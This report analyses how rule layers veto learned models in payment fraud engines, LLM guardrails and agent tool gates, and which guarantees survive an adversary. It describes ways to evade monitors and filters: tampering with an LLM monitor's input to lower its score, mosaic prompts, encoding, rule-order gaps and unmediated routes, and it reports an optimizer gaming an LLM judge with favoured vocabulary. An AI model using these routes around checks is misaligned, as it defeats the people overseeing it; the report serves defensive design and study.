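# Rule layers that veto learned models: which guarantees hold under adversarial testing

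## What does a veto layer promise?

Many automated systems split a decision between a learned model and a set of written rules. A *learned scorer* is a model trained on data that outputs a risk score or a verdict about a payment, a message or a proposed action. A *rule layer* is a set of written, editable conditions that returns the same decision for the same inputs. A *veto* is a refusal by the rule layer that the learned scorer cannot overturn. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls the mix of learned models and rules the most common architecture in production systems that decide on risk, such as fraud detection. Developers have since put the same arrangement around chat models and *agents*, language models that act through tools such as payment or e-mail functions.

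People usually add a rule layer so they can promise that the system will never do certain things, such as pay out more than a set limit or send customer data to a stranger. How much of that promise holds depends on the kind of rule, where the check happens, and what an attacker can reach.

### The pattern in three settings

In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) draw on their work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai to describe the usual payment engine. When a customer pays, a model computes a score between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability of fraud. Rules then use that score and other facts, such as the amount or the number of payments on the card in the past hour, to accept the payment, decline it, or send it to a human analyst. One payment can trigger several rules that call for different actions, so every rule has a priority and the engine follows the highest-priority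 active rule. Some rules also blacklist a card or an e-mail address, and the engine then declines later payments from that card or address.

The parts around a chat model are different. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, and a second large language model (LLM) that decides whether an output is acceptable, called an *LLM judge*. Temporal, a software company, gives a small worked example of the plainest form of veto in *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. A language model labels a user's text as safe, for review, or to block. Ordinary code then searches the text for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and any match changes the label to "block", whatever label the model chose. The code can make a verdict stricter but never looser. In the demonstration, the model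 labelled a sales message as safe, the code blocked it because it contained an e-mail address, and the system stored the model's reasoning beside the override.

An agent acts by issuing a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and a rule layer can check that request before the function runs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a layer. Its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026), describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests and compares each one with stored policies. One sample policy from AWS lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds only below $500. The gateway denies any call that no policy permits, and it denies any call that matches a "forbid" policy, even if other policies permit it.

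The chat filter and the tool gate act at different moments. Amer and colleagues distinguish a *guard*, which checks a finished output before anyone receives or runs it, from a *monitor*, which checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. Temporal's code is a guard, and the AWS gateway is a monitor. Monitoring is easier because the monitor can check the actual function and amount, while a guard has to infer from text what its effects would be. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions at the edge of the system over judging the text that requests them in advance.

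### When a "block" rule is no veto

An "allow" rule that relies on a learned model's score may override a "block" rule. The payment company Stripe lets merchants write both kinds. According to Stripe's *Rules reference*, the engine checks "allow" rules before "block" rules and stops at the first match. In Stripe's example, a merchant allows payments made within the United States at a normal risk level and blocks payments over $1,000. A domestic payment of $1,500 at normal risk therefore goes through. Stripe's learned model sets the risk level, so its output helps determine whether the $1,000 limit applies.

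A built-in rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* works the same way by design. It blocks a payment that fails the card issuer's security code check, unless Stripe evaluates the payment as low risk. That may be a sensible commercial choice, since card issuers themselves approve some payments that fail the check, but the rule is not a veto because the score can override it. Stripe advises merchants to keep allow rules to a minimum because they also override its default rules.

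Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses the opposite order. In its "auto mode", added in March 2026, a separate classifier model reviews each action before it runs (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Organisations can also set deny rules centrally. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules take effect before the classifier reviews the action, and nothing can override them. Anthropic also states that the program, not the model, enforces these permission rules, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

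The same product also accepts "hard deny" entries, which administrators write in ordinary prose and the classifier interprets. An entry in a settings file belongs to the component that executes it, so these entries are part of the learned scorer rather than the rule layer. They share the scorer's errors, although the documentation describes them as unconditional.

### Why anyone combines the two

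Rules are easy to read and quick to change. A Stripe merchant can write one line, test it against recent payments, apply it at first to 5% of the payments it matches, and withdraw it the same day. Changing one behaviour of a trained model is slower and less predictable. Rules also stay the same when someone manipulates the model. Temporal gives this as its reason for the pattern, noting that language models can make things up and are open to *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, lacks guaranteed reliability because its classifications depend on how well the model understands the categories and how accurately it predicts.

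Rules become outdated, however, and they cover only the cases someone thought to write down. Aparício and colleagues note that fraudsters often change their strategies, and a schematic example in their paper shows how an alert rule that works well at first can end up flagging only legitimate payments. Their software could maintain the system's performance with about half of the original rules at one of the two companies they studied, and with about a fifth at the other.

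*AgentTrust* (2026) measured how much writing extra rules helps with agents that run commands on computer systems. A hand-written pack of rules for cloud and software-deployment systems, developed on one set of cases and tested on another, raised accuracy from 48% to 56%. Accuracy did not change in the categories where danger depends on meaning; on supply-chain threats, for example, it stayed at 50%. The paper's explanation is that a harmful command often looks the same as a harmless one. An engineer who is debugging may fetch a stored password with the same command as a thief, so a rule that matches one matches the other. The paper proposes a learned layer of its own, which is a reason for caution about its account of what rules cannot do, but it also reports that a rule set tuned as hard as possible levelled off too.

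Rules then handle the clear cases and a model handles the rest, though the two are rarely fully separate. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a policy may base its decision on a score from a learned filter, such as how closely a text resembles an attack. The deterministic policy then depends on a model's estimate.

### Four claims inside one word

AWS advertises its gate as "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees". A buyer could take "guarantee" to mean that the system never breaks a fixed rule, that its errors stay below a stated rate, that someone can reconstruct every decision afterwards, or that the outcome is safe. Each claim needs different evidence, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

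*The system never breaks a fixed rule.* Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that sends e-mail and moves money under three policies. It must not transfer more than a set sum to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user withdraws access, or e-mail personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Each policy depends on *predicates*, the yes-or-no facts that a rule tests. A program can add up the day's transfers and look up whether the assistant still has access, so it can enforce the first two policies exactly. Whether a text contains personal information is also a predicate, but only a fallible judge can decide it, so a mistake by the judge can cause the third policy to be misapplied.

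A check is *sound* if it lets nothing forbidden through, and *exact* if it also blocks nothing permitted. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that blocks everything is sound. Exactness is possible for some rules and provably impossible for others.

*Errors stay below a stated rate.* This is usually the strongest promise available for a rule about meaning. An engineer sets the judge's threshold using labelled examples and derives a bound on the share of violations it will miss. Ray's bound holds on average, and meeting it may require blocking everything. It also holds only if the violations in use resemble those in the sample. An attacker who rewrites a request to look innocent breaks that resemblance, so Ray says that calibration on ordinary traffic does not transfer to that case. Amer and colleagues want a ban on content defined by its meaning or effect to be written as a tolerated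 error rate, along with the expected use and the expected adversary.

*Someone can reconstruct every decision.* Solozobov gives the case of a payment that scores 0.72, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. If the log holds the score, the threshold and the path through the rules, an investigator can replay the decision. But the investigator can't tell from the replay whether 0.75 was a reasonable threshold for that kind of payment, or whether the model was fit for the job.

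*The outcome is safe.* Customers and regulators care about this claim, but a rule layer cannot establish it alone. The rules must also be right, and the facts they are applied to must be true. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can do harm by withholding a warning or remedy that someone needed, so even perfect enforcement would not show that the policy was good. Ray limits the word "certified" to enforcement over given facts or to a statistical bound, and explicitly does not claim general semantic safety.

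*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) reports a test that shows the gap between the first claim and the last. Zabolotnii built a set of mandatory gates that a coding agent must pass before it can write to a file. If any gate fails, the write is blocked, however high the scores elsewhere. The gates are *fail-closed*, meaning that they also block the write when a fact is missing or a check breaks. A model from another vendor then wrote 124 new cases blind, 79 of them with a deliberate fault. The gates admitted 35 of the 79, or 44%. The decision rule worked as written throughout, but no detector looked for the faults that got through. A rule that added up weighted risk signals, tuned with hindsight on the earlier cases, also admitted 35. The cases are synthetic, and the 44% does not estimate how often such faults occur in real use. The test does show that a veto layer can apply its rules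 without error and still miss a large share of the faults they were meant to stop.

### What an adversary may control

All four claims are harder to uphold when someone is trying to defeat the system, and how much harder depends on the attacker. A *threat model* states the conditions under which a defence should hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides it into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by similar criteria and adds the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

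A security claim is hard to test without a threat model. If a vendor says only that "the gate stops fraud", a critic can refute the claim by imagining a thief with the administrator's password, and the vendor can dismiss any real failure as an attack the gate was never meant to stop. The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and adjusts to it, so attacks written before the gate existed can't test it against one.

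For a rule layer on top of a learned model, the capabilities come down to five things an attacker might hold:

- The input. Anyone can write a message to a chatbot or fill in a payment form, and an outsider can plant text in a web page or an e-mail that an agent will later read.
- The learned score. Attackers seldom write the number themselves, but they can push it. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment that held back every tool call to which an LLM monitor gave 3 out of 10 or more, until a human had decided. When the deployment's own testers tampered with the text the monitor read, the mean score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs dropped below the threshold. The harshest assumption is that the attacker can set the score to any value at all.
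- The facts the rules read. Stripe's documentation includes a sample rule that always allows a payment if the customer's record carries the entry "Trusted: true", so whoever can write that entry can pass the check. Leaving a fact out may work too. Stripe treats any comparison with a missing value as false, so a rule that blocks a certain e-mail domain does nothing when the checkout page collected no address. The remedy is *trusted evidence*, meaning facts taken from records that neither the model nor the attacker can write.
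- The rules themselves. Stripe lets only account owners, administrators and developers create them. Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored inside a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions along.
- The route around the check. The AWS gate evaluates the traffic that passes through its gateway, and a tool the agent can reach by another path escapes it. *Complete mediation* is the condition that every consequential action passes through the check. Wording can open a gap as well: Anthropic warns that a rule matching the first words of a command misses the same action written another way.

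Each of these needs its own test. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, cautions that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared across different ones. For example, a low rate against hostile e-mails is no evidence of how the system would handle forged account records.

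Whether the $500 refund limit holds depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can make the agent's model request anything still can't exceed the limit on a single refund, because the policy checks the amount in the request and ignores the model's reasons. The limit gives no protection if the attacker can edit the policy or reach the refund service without going through the gateway. Even an attacker who controls only the model can obtain a hundred refunds of $499, each within the limit, unless another rule caps the running total.

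## Which rules can be enforced without error?

A program can check the $500 refund limit without error because it only has to compare two numbers. Other rules are harder to check. Suppose a company gives an agent a mail tool, lets it run the programs it writes, and forbids it from sending mail outside the company. A monitor can apply this rule without error by reading the recipient's address just before each message goes out. A guard can try to apply it earlier, by reading a program the agent has written and working out whether the program would send such a message. No guard can do this correctly for every program, however well it is engineered.

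### What an algorithm can decide

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if a single algorithm finishes and gives the right answer for every input. "Does this address end in the company's domain?" is decidable, since a program can compare the characters one by one. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of filtering language models, gives the example of checking whether the brackets in a text are balanced. A question is still decidable even if the algorithm needs a million years to answer it.

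Some precisely worded questions are undecidable, meaning that no single method can answer them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. If a checker could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted a loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker cannot exist, although people can still settle the question for many individual programs.

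### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues extend this to guards. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings and let the guard see both the prompt and the output. They assume that the model can emit every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random choices. They prove that, under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction is easy. If an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden, the guard runs that algorithm and blocks whatever it flags.

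For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a given string is forbidden. We run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces the string. This search always ends because the model can emit every string. We then give the guard the prompt and the string, and its verdict is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together decide the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard.

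The proof doesn't depend on how the guard works internally, so a guard that is itself a language model faces the same limit, however capable the model. Randomness doesn't help either, because for an undecidable policy, any randomized guard will be wrong with a probability of at least one half on some output.

The second part of the theorem states that every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many errors, an engineer could add a finite list of corrections and make it exact, which the first part rules out. A sound guard's only errors are permitted strings that it blocks, so it must block infinitely many of them. Likewise, a guard that never blocks a permitted string must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

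Amer and colleagues show that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary guard and determine whether it is sound, even when the policy is decidable. Consider a guard that blocks a text unless some unrelated program halts within as many steps as the text has characters. If the program never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If it does halt, the guard passes every text above a certain length, including forbidden ones. Deciding whether such guards are sound would therefore require solving the halting problem. An inspector can still prove that a particular guard is sound.

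### From banned words to programs

The simplest guard for the mail rule bans a pattern by blocking any output that contains an e-mail address outside the company's domain. Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard exists for every *regular* pattern, meaning one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in a single pass through the text. The check takes one step per character. Regular patterns can include some context, so a guard can, for example, ban a word unless a particular word comes right after it.

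The guard matches its pattern without error, but the pattern only approximates the company's intended rule. The guard blocks a report that quotes a customer's address, and it allows a program that looks up an outside address only when it runs. Enforcing the intended rule on a program's text would require determining what the program will do.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell the two groups apart in every case. Rice's original version covers the results that programs return. A program can send a harmful message without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues prove a version that covers the sequence of actions a program performs.

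The mail rule illustrates the proof. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P without sending anything and then, if P halts, sends one message to an outside address. The second program breaks the mail rule exactly when P halts. A guard that judged every such program correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such guard exists.

A tester who runs a rule-breaking program in isolation, on the input that triggers the violation, will eventually see the forbidden message. No comparable procedure can confirm that every safe program is safe, because a program that has run for a year without sending the message may still send it tomorrow.

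Engineers can make the check exact by asking a narrower question. For example, the guard can always decide whether a program will send outside mail within its first million steps on a given input, by running it for a million steps in a test environment. Engineers can also restrict the model to programs that must finish within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from their text. Restricting only the format of the programs, without limiting what they can compute, does not help.

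Security researchers knew the general form of this limit before language models existed. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show that a check accepting or rejecting a program before it runs can enforce exactly those policies that are decidable properties of programs. They also distinguish two reasons an enforcement mechanism might fail. It may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case no mechanism with the same observations would do better. Or it may have the information but lack the computing power to use it, in which case a different mechanism might succeed.

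MISRA C, a set of industrial guidelines for writing programs in the language C, sorts its rules in a similar way. Embedded Computing Design's *Does automated enforcement in static analysis provide all you need?* reports that the 2012 edition has 116 decidable rules, 27 undecidable rules and 16 "directives". A directive is a guideline that a tool doesn't have enough information to check, such as the requirement that all code be traceable to documented requirements. People who write policies for AI agents could label their rules the same way, so that buyers would know which ones to expect a tool to enforce exactly.

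### Stopping the action instead of predicting it

A monitor avoids the halting problem because it lets the agent's program run and checks the address only when a message is about to go out, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions contains a violation. This is trivial for a list of named actions, because the algorithm only has to look for them. The monitor blocks every outside message and never stops a program that follows the rule, even though no guard could have sorted these programs correctly before they ran.

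The result requires that the policy name the harmful actions and that the monitor be able to observe and stop every action. The theorem assumes this complete mediation and does not guarantee it. Naming the actions can also be laborious. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the definition of "send" omits one of them, a message sent that way will go out even if the monitor applies the definition perfectly.

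The monitor also loses its advantage when the violation lies in the content of a message. Suppose the company forbids its agent to send anyone a program that would delete the recipient's files. Before allowing the message, the monitor has to determine whether the attached program would do that, which is the guard's undecidable problem again. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could enforce the rule exactly, because it could observe the program trying to delete files and stop it.

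### Why a monitor can only prevent

This line of work on monitors began with Schneider's paper. He studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and end the program when it is about to break a policy. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. In the first, it allows every action. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it allows everything except sending messages. With a little more memory, a monitor can also keep a running total, which it needs to stop a series of $499 refunds.

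Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies requiring that some "bad thing" never happens during a run. A monitor observes only one run of the program, so whether that run satisfies the policy can't depend on other runs. The monitor also can't observe future steps, so it has to stop a run that has broken the policy even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might end before reaching that step. And since the monitor can only step in after a finite number of actions, every violation must be detectable at some definite point in the run. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

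This excludes some rules that a company might want. Schneider considers a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything other than serving that customer after the payment, but it can't make the program continue. If the program halts, the customer has paid for nothing, and the monitor has had no forbidden action to block. A rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer's e-mail can't be enforced for the same reason, since at any moment the answer might still come.

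Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property, but that may not make it enforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that no one may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing and the deadline is still missed. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

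Rules about information fall outside the class for another reason. Suppose an agent may send outside mail as long as it reveals nothing about the company's customers. Whether a message reveals something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the customer records had been different. A monitor observes only the current run, so it can't make that comparison. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no outside mail after reading a customer record". This prevents leaks if the agent can learn about customers only from those records, but it also blocks many harmless messages.

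Hamlen and colleagues, Schneider among them, later showed that no monitor can enforce some of the policies in Schneider's class. For a monitor that can only stop the program, an enforceable policy must be a safety property whose violations an algorithm can recognise. Amer and colleagues point to earlier work showing that monitors can enforce a larger class of policies if they can also insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor might, for example, send an overdue reply itself.

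### When outputs have a maximum length

The theorem about guards assumes a model that can emit every finite string, but real models stop at some maximum length. They therefore have only finitely many possible outputs, and the forbidden ones form a finite list. An algorithm can check any output against that list, so an exact guard exists and the impossibility result does not apply.

The guard exists, but building it requires someone to compile the list, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can produce the correct list for every possible maximum length. Amer and colleagues add that this does not prove that the guard for any particular system is unavailable, or even that it would require a lot of resources. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that undecidability "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malicious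 software as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour remains hard in practice.

The theorem also doesn't limit how well a guard performs on average, because the infinitely many strings that a guard misjudges might be ones that nobody ever produces. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. The guard is a very long allow list. It contains the permitted texts from a finite set that covers nearly everything the model will produce in that pattern of use, and the guard blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, no general method can draw up these lists. We also can't infer much from a low average error about losses to an attacker who picks the outputs.

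An exact guard may exist and still take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using *time-lock puzzles* from cryptography, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the standard version, the solver must square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Whoever created the puzzle knows the two primes that multiply to n and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, even with extra processors.

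In their main theorem, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model cannot block without also blocking innocent prompts. Each harmful instruction is locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Without the solution, the filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones. They defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by arguing that a company with a trusted filter as capable as the model could use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would also have to make sure such a powerful filter was itself safe.

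Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This result depends on a standard of harm that is itself difficult to apply. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognise.

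Both theorems establish that such models can exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct behave in a contrived way. They reply that security flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real damage, as in the 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work on a model whose internals nobody has examined, but it is not evidence that today's models hide instructions in this way. The theorems do not affect the address check on outgoing mail, because comparing an address with a domain takes little computation and requires no judgement about the meaning of the model's output.

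Even with a limit on length, a policy can't be enforced without error if it depends on what the reader can decode. In *LLM Censorship*, an earlier version of their 2024 paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) assume that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. For any harmless-looking text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it. Without information about which codes the recipient knows, a filter therefore can't establish that any output is innocent, so to be consistent it has to permit everything or nothing. The argument requires a model that can apply any code a user describes, and Glukhov and colleagues admit that existing models may not be able to. Their argument is compatible with the result of Amer and colleagues, who define a policy as a set of strings that doesn't depend on the reader.

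### Harm assembled from permitted parts

A check can classify every output correctly and still fail to prevent the harm its policy was written to stop. Glukhov and colleagues describe *mosaic prompts*, in which a user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something the filter would have blocked. Their example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its individual functions can each have ordinary uses, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot determine what the user will build. The problem affects rules about wording as much as rules about meaning. In the worst case Glukhov and colleagues consider, a filter that permits only two different outputs could still let a user recover any forbidden text, one bit per request.

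Attackers can't always use this in practice, because they have to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Sometimes that knowledge is most of what the filter was protecting. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet reveals nothing, because a person who can put the letters in the right order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the risk case by case. They also describe a strict remedy in which the provider approves a fixed set of inputs and outputs in advance and checks all their combinations up to some length. This would turn the model into a large lookup table, and the number of combinations could make the checking impractical.

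Tools can combine permitted instructions into behaviour a policy was meant to prevent, even without a knowledgeable user. Glukhov and colleagues mention an e-mail program that does this. The rule against e-mailing outside addresses has a similar gap. An agent can follow it and still send a customer list to a colleague's mailbox, which may automatically forward everything to a private account. The monitor on the agent's mail tool enforced the rule correctly, since every message it allowed went to an address inside the company. To catch the leak, the company would need a monitor that also tracks forwarding and a rule that covers it.

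## What still holds if the learned score can be anything?

The monitor on the agent's mail tool reads an address, so nothing in the agent's model can change its decision. Many rule layers also read a score from a learned model, and an attacker who can change the score may then be able to change the decision. Only some guarantees still hold in that case, and a few minutes of reading the written rules is usually enough to find out which.

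### The test

The system's decision on a payment is D(x, s), where x is the facts that the rules read, such as the amount and the account, and s is the learned score. D includes every step from these inputs to accepting the payment, declining it or sending it to a person. A promise is a statement about D for some set of facts, such as "we never pay a customer on the sanctions list". The promise holds however the scorer is fooled if and only if it holds for every value of s.

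If a guarantee holds for every possible score, an attacker can't break it by manipulating the scorer. Relying on it doesn't require an estimate of the attacker's skill, and it still holds if someone retrains or replaces the model. If the guarantee fails for some scores, an attacker who can produce one of them can break it, but it may still hold against a weaker attacker who can't. The testers in Zabolotnii's example lowered the monitor's average score but didn't bring it to zero.

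The test needs few trials because most rules compare the score with a few fixed thresholds. Two thresholds divide the scale into three ranges, and for given facts the decision can't change within a range. An engineer without access to the model can therefore cover every possibility with one trial value from each range, plus a fourth trial in which the model returns no score. The test assumes that the facts in x are true, so it doesn't cover forged facts.

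A refusal by the rules stands whatever the model returns if the rules never read the score and the system accepts a request only when both the rules and the model approve it. Such rules can only add refusals. Temporal's word filter has this form.

A rule that uses the score may or may not guarantee a limit, depending on how it uses the score. "Decline if the amount is over $1,000 or the score is at least 0.7" still declines every payment over $1,000. If we replace "or" with "and", the rule allows a payment of any size when the score is below 0.7. Both rules are deterministic and both use the score, so an auditor can't tell from either property whether the limit holds for every score.

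Letting the score soften a refusal has the same effect as the version with "and". Stripe's rule on failed security code checks amounts to "block if the check fails and the risk is not low". If the score can soften a refusal only partly, for example from a block to a request for human approval, the original guarantee no longer holds, but the action still never goes ahead unless a person agrees.

### A payment engine with three rules

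One of the sample rules that Aparício and colleagues give accepts any payment that scores below 0.5. We can build a toy engine around that rule:

- Decline the payment if the customer is on the sanctions list.
- Send the payment to an analyst if the score is 0.75 or higher.
- Accept the payment if the score is below 0.5.

When several rules apply, the one with the highest priority decides. A payment that triggers no rule goes through. The table shows the decision for a customer on the sanctions list under three choices of top rule. In the last two columns, the decline rule comes second.

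| Score | Decline rule on top | Accept rule on top | Review rule on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Decline | Accept | Decline |
| 0.60 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 0.90 | Decline | Decline | Analyst reviews |

The engine declines the payment at every score when the decline rule is on top, so the guarantee holds. If the accept rule is on top instead, the engine accepts the payment whenever the score is below 0.5. This can happen without an attacker, because a fraud model typically estimates whether someone is misusing a card, and a sanctioned customer who pays with their own card may correctly get a score of 0.10.

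With the review rule on top, a high score sends the payment to an analyst, who might approve it. A sanctioned customer would then benefit from looking more suspicious. An engineer who tested only low scores, assuming that attackers always want to look harmless, would miss this. Testing only a score of 0.60 would show no difference between the three engines.

For customers who are not on the list, none of the three engines guarantees anything if the score can take any value. A payment of any size goes through without review if its score is below 0.75. The threshold may still catch plenty of ordinary fraud, but it doesn't limit the loss when someone fools the scorer. A rule that uses only facts, such as the payment amount, can limit it. If the merchant adds "decline any payment over $1,000" above the accept rule, the loss is at most $1,000 per payment, even if the scorer returns 0 for everything.

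The sanctions guarantee depends entirely on the order of the rules, which is easy to change. Aparício and colleagues' software automatically tries new rule priorities when it searches for a better set of rules.

Banks and other regulated firms can fix the order by policy. *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field* (Zhong, 2026) describes a compliance engine that ranks regulatory rejections above risk blocks, and risk blocks above business approvals. The model's risk score counts as soft evidence, which a "hard" regulatory match overrides. This corresponds to the first column in the toy engine.

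Zhong's sanctions check shows how a rule can depend on a score. The engine reads a passport image and computes how similar the customer's details are to entries on the sanctions list. In one case the similarity is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.90, and the engine approves the customer automatically. "The customer is on the list" is therefore the result of comparing a score with a threshold. If an attacker can influence that similarity, it belongs in s, and the decline rule no longer passes the test even though it has top priority. Zhong reports no adversarial test of this design.

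### One-way override

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a formula for the refusal-only design. The formula comes from PROCTOR, a system that automatically rewrites prompts for agents, most of which review contracts. One language model proposes a patch to a prompt, and another, called the Teacher, grades it. Ordinary code also checks the patch by counting the edits and added examples, searching for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirming that the patched prompt still parses and asks for the same output format.

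PROCTOR applies a patch only if it passes these mechanical checks and the Teacher approves it. A patch that fails the checks is therefore never applied, even if the Teacher approves it. In Wahi's words, "a mechanical rejection overrides a Teacher approval, never the reverse".

If we set T to 1 for every patch, as if the Teacher had been fooled completely, patches with too many edits are still rejected, but every patch that passes M gets in. The remaining guarantee therefore covers only what the mechanical checks cover. Wahi acknowledges that the search for file-reading instructions matches only known phrasings, so a patch that has the same effect in other words would pass.

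PROCTOR also runs the agent on a set of training cases after applying a patch, and reverts the patch if the pass rate falls. This caught six patches that the Teacher had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But in some of Wahi's test suites, another language model decides whether a case passes, so the pass rate is also a learned score. Wahi reports that an optimizer once raised the measured quality of an agent's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by filling the agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judging model scored highly, although the agent got no better at finding defects. A check based on that judge's pass rate would keep such a patch.

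The formula proves what the override can guarantee, and Wahi's count of rejected and reverted changes adds little to it. Wahi reports 13 in about fifty rounds of optimization and presents each as a bad change that the system prevented, which is too generous. Two were patches with too many examples, but Wahi says elsewhere that the written instructions allowed three examples while the code allowed one, so the optimizer could follow its instructions and still be rejected. Another patch replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. By Wahi's own account, the automated selection step promoted that patch and only a human audit caught it. Nobody was attacking the system from outside during these rounds.

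### NEXUS, case by case

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for tool-using agents that combines rules with a score. Before the agent runs anything, it has to submit a plan that lists the tool calls in order, with their arguments, the permissions they need and their estimated cost.

Nine rules check the plan. They cover missing permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, spending limits, suspicious patterns, ambiguous scope, overly broad scope, and privileged actions driven by untrusted input. Each violation has a severity: low, medium, high or critical. A separate inspector searches the arguments for things like passwords and suspicious web addresses, and its findings count the same way as rule violations.

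The learned part is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. It uses nine features of the plan, including the number of steps, the total cost and whether any step deletes something. NEXUS then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision.

The printed policy is a list of cases that NEXUS checks from top to bottom, stopping at the first match:

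1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and a score of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical violation and a score below 0.75: ask for confirmation.
4. Any high-severity violation: ask for confirmation.
5. Any medium-severity violation: send back for revision.
6. A score of at least 0.70: ask for confirmation.
7. Anything else: allow.

Hossain and colleagues do not work out the worst case over all scores, so the table below was derived for this report from their printed policy.

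| Violations in the plan | Score 0.75 or above | Score from 0.70 to just under 0.75 | Score below 0.70 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more critical | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Exactly one critical | Block | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |
| No critical, at least one high | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |
| No critical or high, at least one medium | Revise | Revise | Revise | Revise |
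| Only low, or none | Confirm | Confirm | Allow | Allow |

Two critical violations always lead to a block, because that case comes first and doesn't use the score. With exactly one critical violation, a score below 0.75 lowers the block to a request for confirmation. The score has no effect on plans whose worst violation is high or medium, since cases 4 and 5 don't use it and come before case 6. A plan with no violations, or only low-severity ones, can go ahead if its score is below 0.70.

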